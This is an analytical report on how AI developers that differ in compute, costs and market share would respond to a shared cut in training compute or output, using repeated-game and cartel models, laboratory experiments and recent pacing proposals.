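# How unequal AI developers respond to a shared cut in compute or output

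## What a shared cut would limit, and how AI developers differ

A shared cut is a limit on training compute, output or research speed that applies to several AI developers at the same time, either because they agreed to it or because a government ordered it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Output is what a developer supplies to its customers, meaning new models and paid use of its models. Pacing, a word that became common in the industry in 2026, means advancing capabilities more slowly than a developer could, without stopping. The developers that a shared cut binds are its members, and all others are outsiders. A member defects when it uses more compute, or supplies more output, than its share allows.

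Whether a developer complies with a shared cut would depend on its circumstances and on what exactly the cut limits. Developers hold different amounts of compute on different terms, some live on what their models earn while others have a parent company with an advertising business, and only one can be in the lead. Like any group of rivals, each would prefer that the others do the cutting, but that shared incentive can't by itself explain why some would comply and others not.

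### Four kinds of limit

A ceiling on the size of one training run forbids any single run above a set number of FLOP. It would constrain only developers with the chips and money for the very largest runs, and even they could work around much of it. A developer with the processing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The ceiling would also not limit experiments. Epoch AI estimates that these, and not final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

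A percentage cut in total compute affects every member, but it hurts most the developers that are using all their chips and must pay for them whether or not they run. The size of the loss also depends heavily on the baseline, the past or assumed level from which the cut is measured. If each member may use only 80% of last year's compute, a developer whose compute has stayed flat loses a fifth of it, while one whose compute would have quadrupled loses four fifths of what it would otherwise have used.

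A cut in output hurts developers that depend on selling access to their models much more than a developer whose parent company earns its money elsewhere. It hardly works at all for models with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. For this reason, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) proposes that participating developers not release the weights of the most capable models.

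If a limit on research speed caps how fast the world's best model may improve, it constrains the leading developer first. A cap on how fast each developer may improve instead disadvantages everyone behind the leader, because they can no longer move up the ranking.

Research speed is hard to observe, so regulators would probably limit research compute instead, and the two do not move in step. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the pace of capability research as

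pace = φ(F) · (x · K)^ε

where K is a developer's total compute, x the share that goes to capability research, F the capability of the model that helps with the research, and φ(F) how productive research is with a model of that capability. The exponent ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in pace when research compute changes by one percent. Gan sets it at one half. Halving research compute then lowers the pace to 71% of what it was, and a regulator who wanted to halve the pace would have to take away three quarters of the compute. In his scenario φ also grows tenfold between the start and the end of the period, so the same amount of compute buys ever faster progress. Both numbers are assumptions of a scenario and nobody has measured them inside a company, but any ε below one gives the same qualitative result: a compute cut slows research by less than its face value.

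### How much compute they have, and on what terms

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover the five US developers with the most compute. The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has published several years of capacity figures, measured in electrical power, and because Google and Meta do not say how much of their hardware their AI laboratories get.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval | Whose chips |
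|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | mostly rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | the parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | mostly the parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | mostly its own |

The largest of the five thus had nearly three times the compute of the smallest. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models, recommender systems and non-language AI. A cut that applied only to these five would leave out most of the world's AI chips, although few of those chips were training the most capable models.

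Not all AI developers own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google alone holding about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their compute from such companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). If the rules allow it, an owner whose AI laboratory has to cut its use of chips can move them to its advertising systems or lease them to another company. SpaceXAI already leases chips to a competitor. In 2026 it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, whose rent for that and part of Colossus 2 comes to as much as $15 billion a year.

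A developer that rents its compute may have less room to save money by computing less, as Anthropic's contracts show. The company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Reuters, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), put its planned compute spending at no less than $518 billion over a decade, with about 80% non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The total is uncertain because the public filing blacks it out. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $567 billion as its upper figure, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) arrives at roughly $800 billion. On any of these totals, if the 80% share is about right, a compute cut would take away the use of the chips but leave Anthropic owing most of the bill.

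Developers also grow at different rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) compares Anthropic's fourfold annual growth with a threefold rate for OpenAI. A quota (the amount a member may use) based on an old baseline would therefore constrain Anthropic more than OpenAI.

### What the compute is for

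In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving its users. In the first half of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion compute bill on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The small remainder went to free access. A year earlier, the share for paying customers had been as high as 44%.

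If both companies lost 20% of their total compute and took the whole cut out of research to protect their customers, OpenAI's research share would fall from 50 to 30 points, a loss of 40%, and Anthropic's from 66 to 46, a loss of 30%. With Gan's exponent of one half, OpenAI's research would slow by about 23% and Anthropic's by about 17%. If they protected research instead, OpenAI would lose 40% of its capacity to serve users, and Anthropic would lose nearly three quarters of its capacity to serve paying customers. The comparison is rough because it sets chips in one year against dollars in another. But it does show that the same percentage cut can cause quite different losses for two companies in the same business, and that which company loses more depends on whether each protects research or customers.

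A limit on research alone would have a different effect. Anthropic reports in its filing that demand for its models has consistently exceeded its compute, and it describes its chips as a single pool that it can direct to any use. It could move chips from research to serving paying customers, so the limit might even raise its revenue for a while. A developer with weak demand would have idle hardware. Gan treats the effect on Anthropic as uncertain, because the same filing warns that some of the company's infrastructure might prove poorly suited to its needs.

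How long a company can bear either loss depends on its revenue. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. Google and Meta can draw on income from their older businesses, but only up to a point. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending at both companies now exceeds their cash from operations.

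### Rank, weights and country

A developer's capability rank does not follow directly from its compute. Anthropic ranked third in compute in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. In late November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, the highest of any public model. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked between it and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. The two rankings are eleven months apart and Anthropic's compute grew fast in between, so the mismatch may be smaller than it looks.

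Many Chinese developers publish their weights, while the leading US models are closed. Estimates of how far the Chinese models lag behind range from three to nine months. The nine-month figure is a projection that assumes tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, puts the lag at about six and a half months, even though the United States has about sixteen times as much compute for training. A follower evidently needs far less compute than the leader to stay about half a year behind.

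China as a whole had the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 by the same institute's count, about as much as Google alone held at the end of 2025. It reached roughly a million of these through foreign cloud services. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates Chinese investment in AI at 15 to 20% of the American level. US export controls on chips already impose a cut on these developers without their agreement. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases after Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. An equal percentage cut for everyone could look to such a company like a way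 of making the existing gap permanent.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the repeated game

In game theory, the prisoner's dilemma describes rivals who would all gain from restraint but do not show it. Suppose two developers each decide once whether to cut, without knowing the other's choice. If both cut, each gets a payoff of 3; if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cuts, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Whatever its rival does, a developer gains by not cutting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so neither cuts and each gets 1. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the idea to the AI companies of 2026, whose employees wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

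Real developers meet again and again, and a repeated game can sustain a restraint that a single round cannot. Suppose each keeps to the cut as long as the other does, and returns to full speed for good after a defection. The choice is then between a steady payoff C from the cut, and one period of the higher payoff D followed by the lower payoff P for ever after. How a developer compares them depends on its discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to profit one period later. With δ = 0.9, a million dollars next year counts as much as $900,000 today. Keeping to the cut pays at least as well when

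C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δP / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The fraction on the right is the critical discount factor. In the example it is (4 − 3) / (4 − 1), or one third, so only a very impatient developer would defect.

Developers may have different payoffs. Suppose a second developer gets only 2 from the shared cut, because it has to leave rented chips idle, and could get 5 by defecting, because it has customers waiting. Its critical discount factor is (5 − 2) / (5 − 1), or three quarters, so it may defect even if it is as patient as the first developer, which complies. A third developer, a challenger that is counting on overtaking the leader, gets 1 under the cut and 2 when everybody races. If it gets 4 by defecting, the formula gives 3/2, and since a discount factor can't exceed 1, no amount of patience makes it comply. This developer does not face a prisoner's dilemma,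 because it prefers the race to the shared cut. It would need a payment or a legal order before it joined.

The formula assumes that rivals notice a defection before the defector has gained from it, and that there is a next period in which they can respond. These assumptions may not hold in AI development. If one breach can win the race outright, the threat of later punishment won't deter it.

### Cartel and commons

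A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to supply less so that the price rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price equals 12 minus the total number of units they sell. If they compete, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16. If they agree to sell 3 each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18, at the buyers' expense. The agreement is fragile because a firm that secretly sells 4.5 units while the other sells 3 earns 20.25.

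A commons is a resource that many people use and none of them controls, such as a lake with ten fishing boats. If catching an extra tonne of fish earns one boat $1,000 now but reduces the value of later catches by $200 for each of the ten boats, that boat gains $800 while the ten together lose $1,000. They would gain from a common limit even if the price of fish did not change.

The main difference is that a cartel cuts output to raise its members' profit, while the users of a commons cut back to avoid a shared loss. The temptation to cheat is much the same in both, and either way an outsider benefits without giving anything up, by selling at the higher price or fishing in the fuller lake.

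A cut in AI development can protect a commons and raise prices at the same time. If faster progress makes a catastrophe for everyone more likely, safety is the commons, and slower progress protects both developers and the public. But lower output also makes AI services more expensive. A joint slowdown in research would also save the members some of what they spend to keep up with each other, and research is the main source of Anthropic's operating loss. Contracts that must be paid regardless of use would reduce that saving. Developers therefore have two motives to join, which may be strong in different companies. The higher price is worth most to the firm with the most to sell, and the lower risk matters most to the firm that takes the danger most seriously. This mix of motives is also why antitrust law comes up in almost every discussion of pacing.

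### The proposals

Alaga and Schuett's 2023 scheme would pause work when a model failed a test, rather than set a standing limit. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others pause work on similar models once they learn of the failure. The developer then investigates and adds safeguards, and work resumes when the models meet certain safety thresholds. The pause covers training, new releases, access to similar models already on the market, and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, an auditor that several developers share, and law. Under all four, the burden falls on developers near the front, because a developer with no similar model has nothing to pause.

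More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' statement of July 2026. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but it does not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

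Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* sets out the three steps of his plan. Each leading developer would give independent evaluators permanent access to check its safety practices; companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress; and democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where they can verify it. The second step would in effect limit research speed. Amodei does not want training to halt, and he concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November he published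 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation.

Other designs divide compute among uses instead of slowing it directly. According to Gan's summary, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research, and a monthly limit on risk.

Amodei also sets an upper limit on his second step. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead. On the estimates above, that lead is between three and nine months. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the limit could ever be set as a number. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

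## How size and cost change the gain from an output cut and from breaking it

The repeated-game examples above took each developer's payoffs as given. For a cut in output, we can derive those payoffs from the firms' costs and what buyers will pay. This shows why a large, low-cost firm and a small, high-cost firm want different things from the same agreement.

### Three firms with different costs

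Suppose three firms sell the same product, and its price is 100 minus the total number of units they supply. Their marginal costs (the cost of supplying one more unit) are 10, 20 and 30. Each firm chooses how much to supply, and they settle on amounts where none could earn more by changing only its own output. The firms then supply 30, 20 and 10 units at a price of 40, and their profits are 900, 400 and 100.

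If all three cut their output by 20%, the price rises to 52 and profits rise to 1,008, 512 and 176. The low-cost firm's profit grows by 12% and the high-cost firm's by 76%, because the price increase of 12 raises the high-cost firm's margin from 10 to 22 and the low-cost firm's from 30 to 42.

The firms would also choose different depths. Let s be the size of the cut, so that a firm which supplied q units now supplies (1 − s)q. In this example a firm's margin under competition equals its output, and a cut of s raises the price by 60s, so the firm earns

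profit = (1 − s) · q · (q + 60s).

A firm's gain from a shared cut s is highest at s = (1 − m)/2, where m is the firm's market share under competition. The three firms have shares of a half, a third and a sixth, so they prefer cuts of 25%, 33% and 42%. A firm gains nothing once s reaches 1 − m, the combined share of its rivals. For the low-cost firm, this happens at a 50% cut, where it earns 900, as it did under competition. Both rules hold for any straight-line demand curve with constant marginal costs. A firm profits from its rivals' cuts and loses from its own, so the larger its market share, the less its rivals' cuts can add to its profit.

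The three firms therefore disagree about the size of the cut even if none of them cheats. The low-cost firm would earn 963 at a cut of 42%, compared with 1,013 at the 25% it prefers. On profit alone, a developer with half the market for AI services would have the same reason to argue for a smaller cut.

### What each firm gains by defecting

A defector raises its output while the others keep to their quotas. After the 20% cut, the low-cost firm's two rivals supply 24 units between them, so the price is 76 minus the firm's own output. Its margin per unit is 66 minus its output, so it maximizes profit by supplying half of 66, or 33 units, and earns 33 × 33, or 1,089. The same calculation gives 24 units and a profit of 576 for the middle firm, and 15 units and a profit of 225 for the high-cost firm.

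The critical discount factor, (D − C)/(D − P), follows directly. For the low-cost firm it is (1,089 − 1,008)/(1,089 − 900), or 0.43.

| | Cost 10 | Cost 20 | Cost 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit under competition (P) | 900 | 400 | 100 |
| Profit under a 20% cut (C) | 1,008 | 512 | 176 |
| Profit while defecting from it (D) | 1,089 | 576 | 225 |
| Critical discount factor, 20% cut | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
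| Critical discount factor, 40% cut | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Critical discount factor, 50% cut | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The agreement lasts only if the condition holds for every member. In *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (Madio and Pignataro, 2022), three firms choose quantities and share the same discount factor. For their agreement to last, that factor must be at least as high as the highest of their three thresholds, which belongs to the least reliable firm.

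At 20% that member is the low-cost firm, even though its profit would rise by only 8% in the period when it defects, against 28% for the high-cost firm. But a return to competition afterwards would cost it only 11% of what it earns under the cut, while the high-cost firm would lose 43%.

In this kind of market the threshold depends only on the firm's market share m and the depth of the cut s:

critical discount factor = s(1 + m)² / [(1 − m)(4m + s(1 − m))].

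For a very small cut, the threshold discount factor is close to zero for all three firms, because the one-time gain from defecting grows with the square of the cut, while the profit a defector later forfeits grows, at first, only in proportion to it. A 5% cut would hold with any discount factor above about 0.12. The weakest member is the high-cost firm for cuts below about 9% and the low-cost firm for deeper cuts.

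### When the largest firm is indispensable

Economists have studied unequal firms mostly in research on tacit collusion, in which rivals keep holding back without an explicit agreement. The incentives are the same under an explicit agreement that no court will enforce.

Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, model firms that compete on price instead of quantity. Each firm has a limited capacity and no other cost, and each buyer buys one unit at any price up to a fixed maximum. A defector undercuts the others slightly and sells everything it can make.

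In a market with 100 buyers and three firms with capacities of 70, 40 and 30, the agreement is most stable if the firms divide the buyers in proportion to capacity, which gives the largest firm 50. Each firm could then sell 40% more than its share by undercutting, which for the largest means selling 70 units. But in a price war the two smaller firms can serve only 70 buyers, so the largest can still sell to the remaining 30 at the full price. Measured in units sold at the full price, the largest firm's payoffs are C = 50, D = 70 and P = 30, so its critical discount factor is 0.5. With three equal firms it would be one third. In such a market the threshold equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, counting each firm's capacity only up to the size of the market.

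Size matters in this way only if the firms other than the largest can't serve every buyer. If the capacities were 80, 60 and 40, the two smaller firms could serve all 100 buyers, and a price war would leave every firm with no profit. The threshold would then be 1 − 100/180, or about 0.44. Dividing the same total capacity differently wouldn't change it, as long as the two smaller firms could still serve all the buyers.

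Compte and colleagues apply the model to Nestlé's takeover of Perrier in 1992. Perrier could have supplied the whole French market for bottled water more than twice over, while Nestlé and its competitor BSN could each have covered about a third of it. Leaving out the small local producers, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.59 before the merger and about 0.74 if Nestlé had simply absorbed Perrier, so the more unequal market would have made collusion harder. Nestlé instead planned to pass Perrier's Volvic brand to BSN, which would have left two firms of similar size. Competition authorities often favour such transfers because they prevent one firm from dominating, but on this analysis they can also make it easier for the remaining firms to collude. That effect worries an authority, but someone designing a shared cut would want it.

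### When the smallest firm is the weak member

Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, reached a different conclusion. In the model, firms choose quantities and own different shares of an asset that affects marginal cost. The smallest firm is most tempted to break the agreement, while the largest is most tempted to avoid carrying out the punishment.

Part of the difference comes from how firms defect in each model. In the price model, a defector sells its full capacity, so its sales rise by the same percentage whatever its size. In a quantity model, a small firm can expand much more, relative to its size, before the falling price makes further expansion unprofitable. In the three-firm example, the high-cost firm would raise its output by 88% if it defected from the 20% cut, and the low-cost firm would raise its output by 38%.

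The rest comes from the punishment. In the three-firm example, the firms punish cheating by going back to ordinary competition, under which the largest firm still does well. Vasconcelos' firms punish more harshly. They flood the market for a while and return to the agreement once all of them have taken part. If the three firms could punish so severely that a defector earned nothing from then on, the critical discount factors for the 20% cut would fall to 0.07, 0.11 and 0.22, and the high-cost firm would replace the low-cost firm as the weakest member of the agreement. When punishment hurts every firm badly, the remaining difference between them is how much they gain by cheating. But the firms have to flood the market themselves, and the largest has the most reason to hold back because it sells the most units at the ruinously low price.

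Economists disagree about whether a low-cost firm is hard to punish. Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, shows that firms which compete on price can punish it as severely as any other firm. Suppose two firms have costs of 10 and 20, and the low-cost firm has defected. The other firm offers to sell at 10. The low-cost firm matches that price and keeps all the customers but earns nothing, and its rival loses nothing because it sells nothing. With this threat, two firms with different costs need a discount factor of one half to sustain some collusion, as two identical firms do. But the punisher has to offer a price below its own cost, and many economists consider such a threat implausible. Miklós-Thal answers that with three or more firms the punishers could take turns.

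Even so, she finds that the firms have more trouble sustaining an outcome when no alternative would make all of them better off. Unless the other firms sell nothing, such an outcome requires a price above the one the low-cost firm would choose for itself. By defecting, this firm therefore gains customers and also gets a price closer to the one it prefers.

Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, find that when firms can't observe each other's sales, collusion becomes harder if the largest firm has more capacity or if the smallest has less. A very small firm that cheats takes so few customers that its rivals may blame weak demand.

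Economic theory is similarly split on the effect of quality differences, which matter a good deal among AI models. *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) contrasts a 1994 model by Häckner, in which the seller of the best product has the strongest incentive to defect, with a 1999 model by Symeonidis, in which the seller of the worst product does. Theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that the leader, or the laggard, will cheat. Who cheats depends on how far each developer can expand and how badly the others can hurt it.

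### Payments between members

Equal percentage cuts waste money when costs differ, because high-cost firms go on producing units that the low-cost firm could make more cheaply. If all three firms in the example cut output by 25%, they supply 45 units at a price of 55 and together earn 1,725. If the low-cost firm made all 45 units, the price would be the same and total profit would be 2,025. That firm could pay the other two what they would have earned under the equal cut and keep the extra 300.

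According to Miklós-Thal, such side payments can make cost differences help an agreement rather than hinder it. A high-cost firm shares in the profit from the low-cost firm's cheaper production if it complies, but has to produce at its own higher cost if it defects. Her model assumes price competition and the harshest possible punishments. With the example's demand and costs, its formula gives a threshold of 0.57, compared with 0.67 for three identical firms.

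The result is weaker with milder punishments, as she notes. If defection leads only to ordinary competition, the firm that makes the payments becomes the one most likely to defect. In the 25% case, the low-cost firm would keep about 1,313 per period after paying the others. If it refused to pay, it could keep 2,025 once and 900 in each later period. Its critical discount factor would be 0.63, compared with 0.53 if all three firms cut by 25% without payments.

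Real cartels have used such payments even though antitrust law forbids them. Miklós-Thal cites the worldwide cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, whose members compensated those that had sold less than their allotted share by buying from them. Dairies in Florida paid competitors not to bid on school milk contracts. AI developers already pay each other for compute. Anthropic, for example, rents SpaceXAI's data centres. Developers could therefore compensate each other by inflating or discounting chip rents, though this would probably be illegal unless a government had approved it.

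### Experiments with unequal firms

In *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2008) tested the capacity model in a laboratory at Royal Holloway College. Sixty participants each played a firm in a market with 300 simulated buyers, who would pay at most 100 per unit. Total capacity was always 402 units, but the number of firms and the division of capacity varied, with six markets of each type. The participants knew all capacities and saw all prices after each period. They played at least 30 periods, after which the game had a five-in-six chance of continuing each time.

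| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Price predicted without collusion | Average price observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32 | 65 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 48 | 44 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66 | 78 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83 | 73 |

The average price with three unequal firms was about a third lower than with three equal ones, although the largest firm had only 40% of capacity instead of 33%. In a regression across all four types of market, unequal capacity lowered the price by about 12 points. Prices in the equal markets were well above the level predicted for firms that don't collude, while prices in the unequal markets were below it. These results support the view that inequality makes restraint harder.

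The critical discount factor did not correctly predict the effect of the number of firms. It is higher for two firms than for three, yet pairs charged about 20 points more than groups of three. It is also doubtful that the equal firms were colluding in the strict sense, because all firms in an equal market charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never twice in a row. The gap between the two kinds of duopoly was only weakly significant (p = 0.085).

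In an earlier experiment by Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), participants chose quantities in markets with two firms. Fonseca and Normann report that these markets were more competitive when the firms had different marginal costs. They suggest that coordination was harder there than in their own experiment, because firms with unequal costs have no obvious agreement to settle on. In their experiment, at Royal Holloway, inequality lowered prices even though the participants could all see that a price of 100 would be best for everybody.

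Outside the laboratory, firms that negotiate openly seem to cope with more inequality than firms that collude tacitly. *Tacit collusion firm asymmetries and numbers* finds that, in European merger cases, the European Commission rarely suspected tacit collusion, and did so mostly in markets with two firms of similar size. Known cartels with explicit agreements often had more members, with less equal sizes. Some inequality may even help. Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012), in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, assume that running a cartel has a cost that the members can't split. Collusion then works best in a moderately unequal market, because one firm is large enough to bear that cost and the small firms still earn enough to stay. A shared cut in AI would have a cost of this kind if one developer had to build the inspection system for everyone.

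### How far AI services fit

AI services have high fixed costs, low marginal costs and a shortage of chips. The low marginal cost matters less than one might expect because, with margins as high as Anthropic's, a defector would make a large profit on each extra sale but also lose a large profit on each sale it lost in the price war that followed. The formula for the three-firm market does not include the general level of costs, and cost differences matter there only because they give the firms different market shares.

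Fixed costs also don't affect the critical discount factor, because a firm pays them whether it complies, defects or competes. The exception is when competition would force a firm to close. Suppose each of the three firms also pays a fixed cost of 150 per period, which it can avoid by closing. Under competition the high-cost firm would lose 50 per period, so it closes. The other two then earn 1,111 and 544 before fixed costs, which is more than either could earn with any equal percentage cut by all three. They would therefore rather let the high-cost firm close than join an agreement that keeps it open. But a firm with non-cancellable compute contracts like Anthropic's would save little by closing, so it keeps selling as long as the price covers its marginal cost.

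Scarce chips make a cut in output easier to keep. Suppose the three firms have only enough capacity for their competitive outputs of 30, 20 and 10 units. A firm that defects then can't expand as much as it would like. The thresholds for the 20% cut fall from 0.43, 0.36 and 0.39 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.24, which makes the smallest firm the most reliable member.

When only one firm has limited capacity, the effect is less regular. In Madio and Pignataro's model, two firms have unlimited capacity and one has little. If the constrained firm is tiny, it has no reason to defect. If it is somewhat larger, the agreement weakens because the big firms have to hold back more to make room for it. At a medium size, the agreement becomes more stable again because the firm has enough spare capacity to threaten the others but too little to take full advantage of defecting. Madio and Pignataro also report that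 a firm short of capacity has a stronger incentive to take part than a firm with high costs, so a developer that lacks chips might be a better member than one that uses its chips inefficiently.

For an AI developer, however, the shortage is partly a choice. A chip that serves a customer can't run an experiment at the same time, so selling more means giving up some research. That loss would be large for a developer close to a breakthrough, and much larger if coming first is worth more than the sales. Anthropic, which uses most of its compute for research and other internal work, could double what it supplies to customers by moving about two fifths of that compute, if its hardware suited both purposes. A limit on output alone would leave a defector free to move its internal compute to customers, whereas a limit on total compute would force a compliant developer to give up some of that compute.

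## Which developers join and which stay outside

The comparisons so far assumed that every developer takes part. But a developer can stay out and serve the customers that members turn away. Whether it gains by staying out depends largely on what would happen to the agreement without it.

### Members and outsiders in one market

Bos and Harrington (2010), in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms*, study whether firms join a cartel when they sell the same product at the same cost but differ in capacity. In each period the members charge a common price. The outsiders charge slightly less, so they sell everything they can make. The remaining buyers go to the members, who divide them in proportion to capacity. If a member undercuts the common price, the members go back to competing and the price falls to cost permanently. The members don't punish outsiders for undercutting, because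 outsiders never agreed to the common price.

An agreement is stable if no member would earn more by leaving and no outsider would earn more by joining. Each firm assumes that no other firm will join or leave, but that the members will adjust their price.

Suppose demand is 100 minus the price, production costs nothing, and five firms have capacities of 45, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Under competition the price falls to zero and buyers take 100 units. If buyers divide their purchases among the firms in proportion to capacity, the two largest firms sell about 59 units and the other three about 41.

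Now the two largest firms form an agreement. The outsiders sell their full 60 units, so the members can sell 40 − p units at a price p. Their revenue, p(40 − p), is highest at a price of 20, where they sell 20 units and earn 400.

| Capacity | Position | Sales under competition | Sales with the agreement | Profit | Profit after switching sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | member | 31 | 10.6 | 212 | 0 |
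| 40 | member | 28 | 9.4 | 188 | 0 |
| 30 | outsider | 21 | 30 | 600 | 320 |
| 20 | outsider | 14 | 20 | 400 | 171 |
| 10 | outsider | 7 | 10 | 200 | 66 |

The members cut their sales by two thirds, or about 39 units, but the outsiders add about 19, so total output falls by only 20%, from 100 units to 80. Leakage, the share of the members' cut that outsiders offset by expanding, is therefore about 48%.

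The members need a discount factor of at least about 0.765 to keep to the agreement. The largest firm could undercut and sell all 45 units at almost 20, earning about 900 once and nothing afterward. It earns 212 per period under the agreement, so its critical discount factor is (900 − 212)/900, or about 0.765. The other member has the same threshold because both quotas are proportional to capacity.

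Neither member wants to leave. If the firm with 40 units of capacity left, the outsiders could together supply the whole market of 100 units, and the remaining member could not sell anything at a price above zero. The firm would therefore earn nothing by leaving, compared with 188 if it stayed.

The firm with 30 units earns much more by staying outside. If it joined, the remaining outsiders would supply 30 units and the members could sell 70 − p. The members would charge 35 and sell 35 units, and the new member would sell 30/115 of those, or about 9 units. It would earn about 320, compared with the 600 it earns by selling 30 units at 20. The price increase from 20 to 35 wouldn't make up for losing more than two thirds of its sales.

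If firms are patient and demand is a straight line, the condition for joining is simple. With total capacity held at 145, an outsider of capacity k joins members with a combined capacity C only if

k² > C² − 45²,

where 45 is the amount by which total capacity exceeds the 100 units that buyers take at a price of zero. With C = 85, the outsider would need a capacity of more than 72, and no firm in this market comes close.

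### Why large firms are more likely to join

A large firm raises the price more by joining than a small firm does, and it loses a smaller percentage of its sales. In the example, the firm with 30 units would raise the price from 20 to 35 and lose 70% of its sales, while the smallest firm would raise the price only to 25 and lose 74%. Bos and Harrington show that a small enough firm never joins, because it would lose a good part of its sales while hardly changing the price.

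A merger can therefore turn two outsiders into a member. In one of Bos and Harrington's examples, scaled to a demand of 100 minus the price, two firms have capacities of 40, three have 20 and three have 10. Only the two largest collude, at a price of 5. If two of the firms with 20 units merge, the new firm would earn 200 outside the agreement and 208 inside it, so it joins, and the price rises to 25. In 100,000 simulated markets, mergers involving a medium-sized firm raised prices most, while mergers between two large firms had almost no effect. Two mid-sized AI developers could have the same effect as a merged firm if they decided together whether to join.

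But the largest firms do not always join. If the firms in the five-firm example are patient enough, those with 45 and 30 units can also form a stable agreement, at a price of 15. The firm with 40 units would then earn 600 as an outsider, over three times what it earns as a member alongside the largest firm, so it would gain by waiting for the smaller firm to join first. Bos and Harrington accept that such agreements are possible but consider those among the largest firms more likely.

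Impatience can enlarge an agreement. With a discount factor of 0.6, the two largest firms can't sustain a price above 6, because at any higher price they would cheat. The third firm would then earn only 180 by staying outside. If it joins, the three can sustain a price of 24 and it earns 288. The stable agreement therefore includes three firms, and total output is 76, slightly lower than the 80 that the two patient firms achieved. A follow-up paper, *Competition Policy and Cartel Size* (Bos and Harrington, 2015), similarly finds that antitrust enforcement can either shrink or enlarge the smallest stable cartels, and that the price can rise when it enlarges them.

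### Agreements among equal firms and countries

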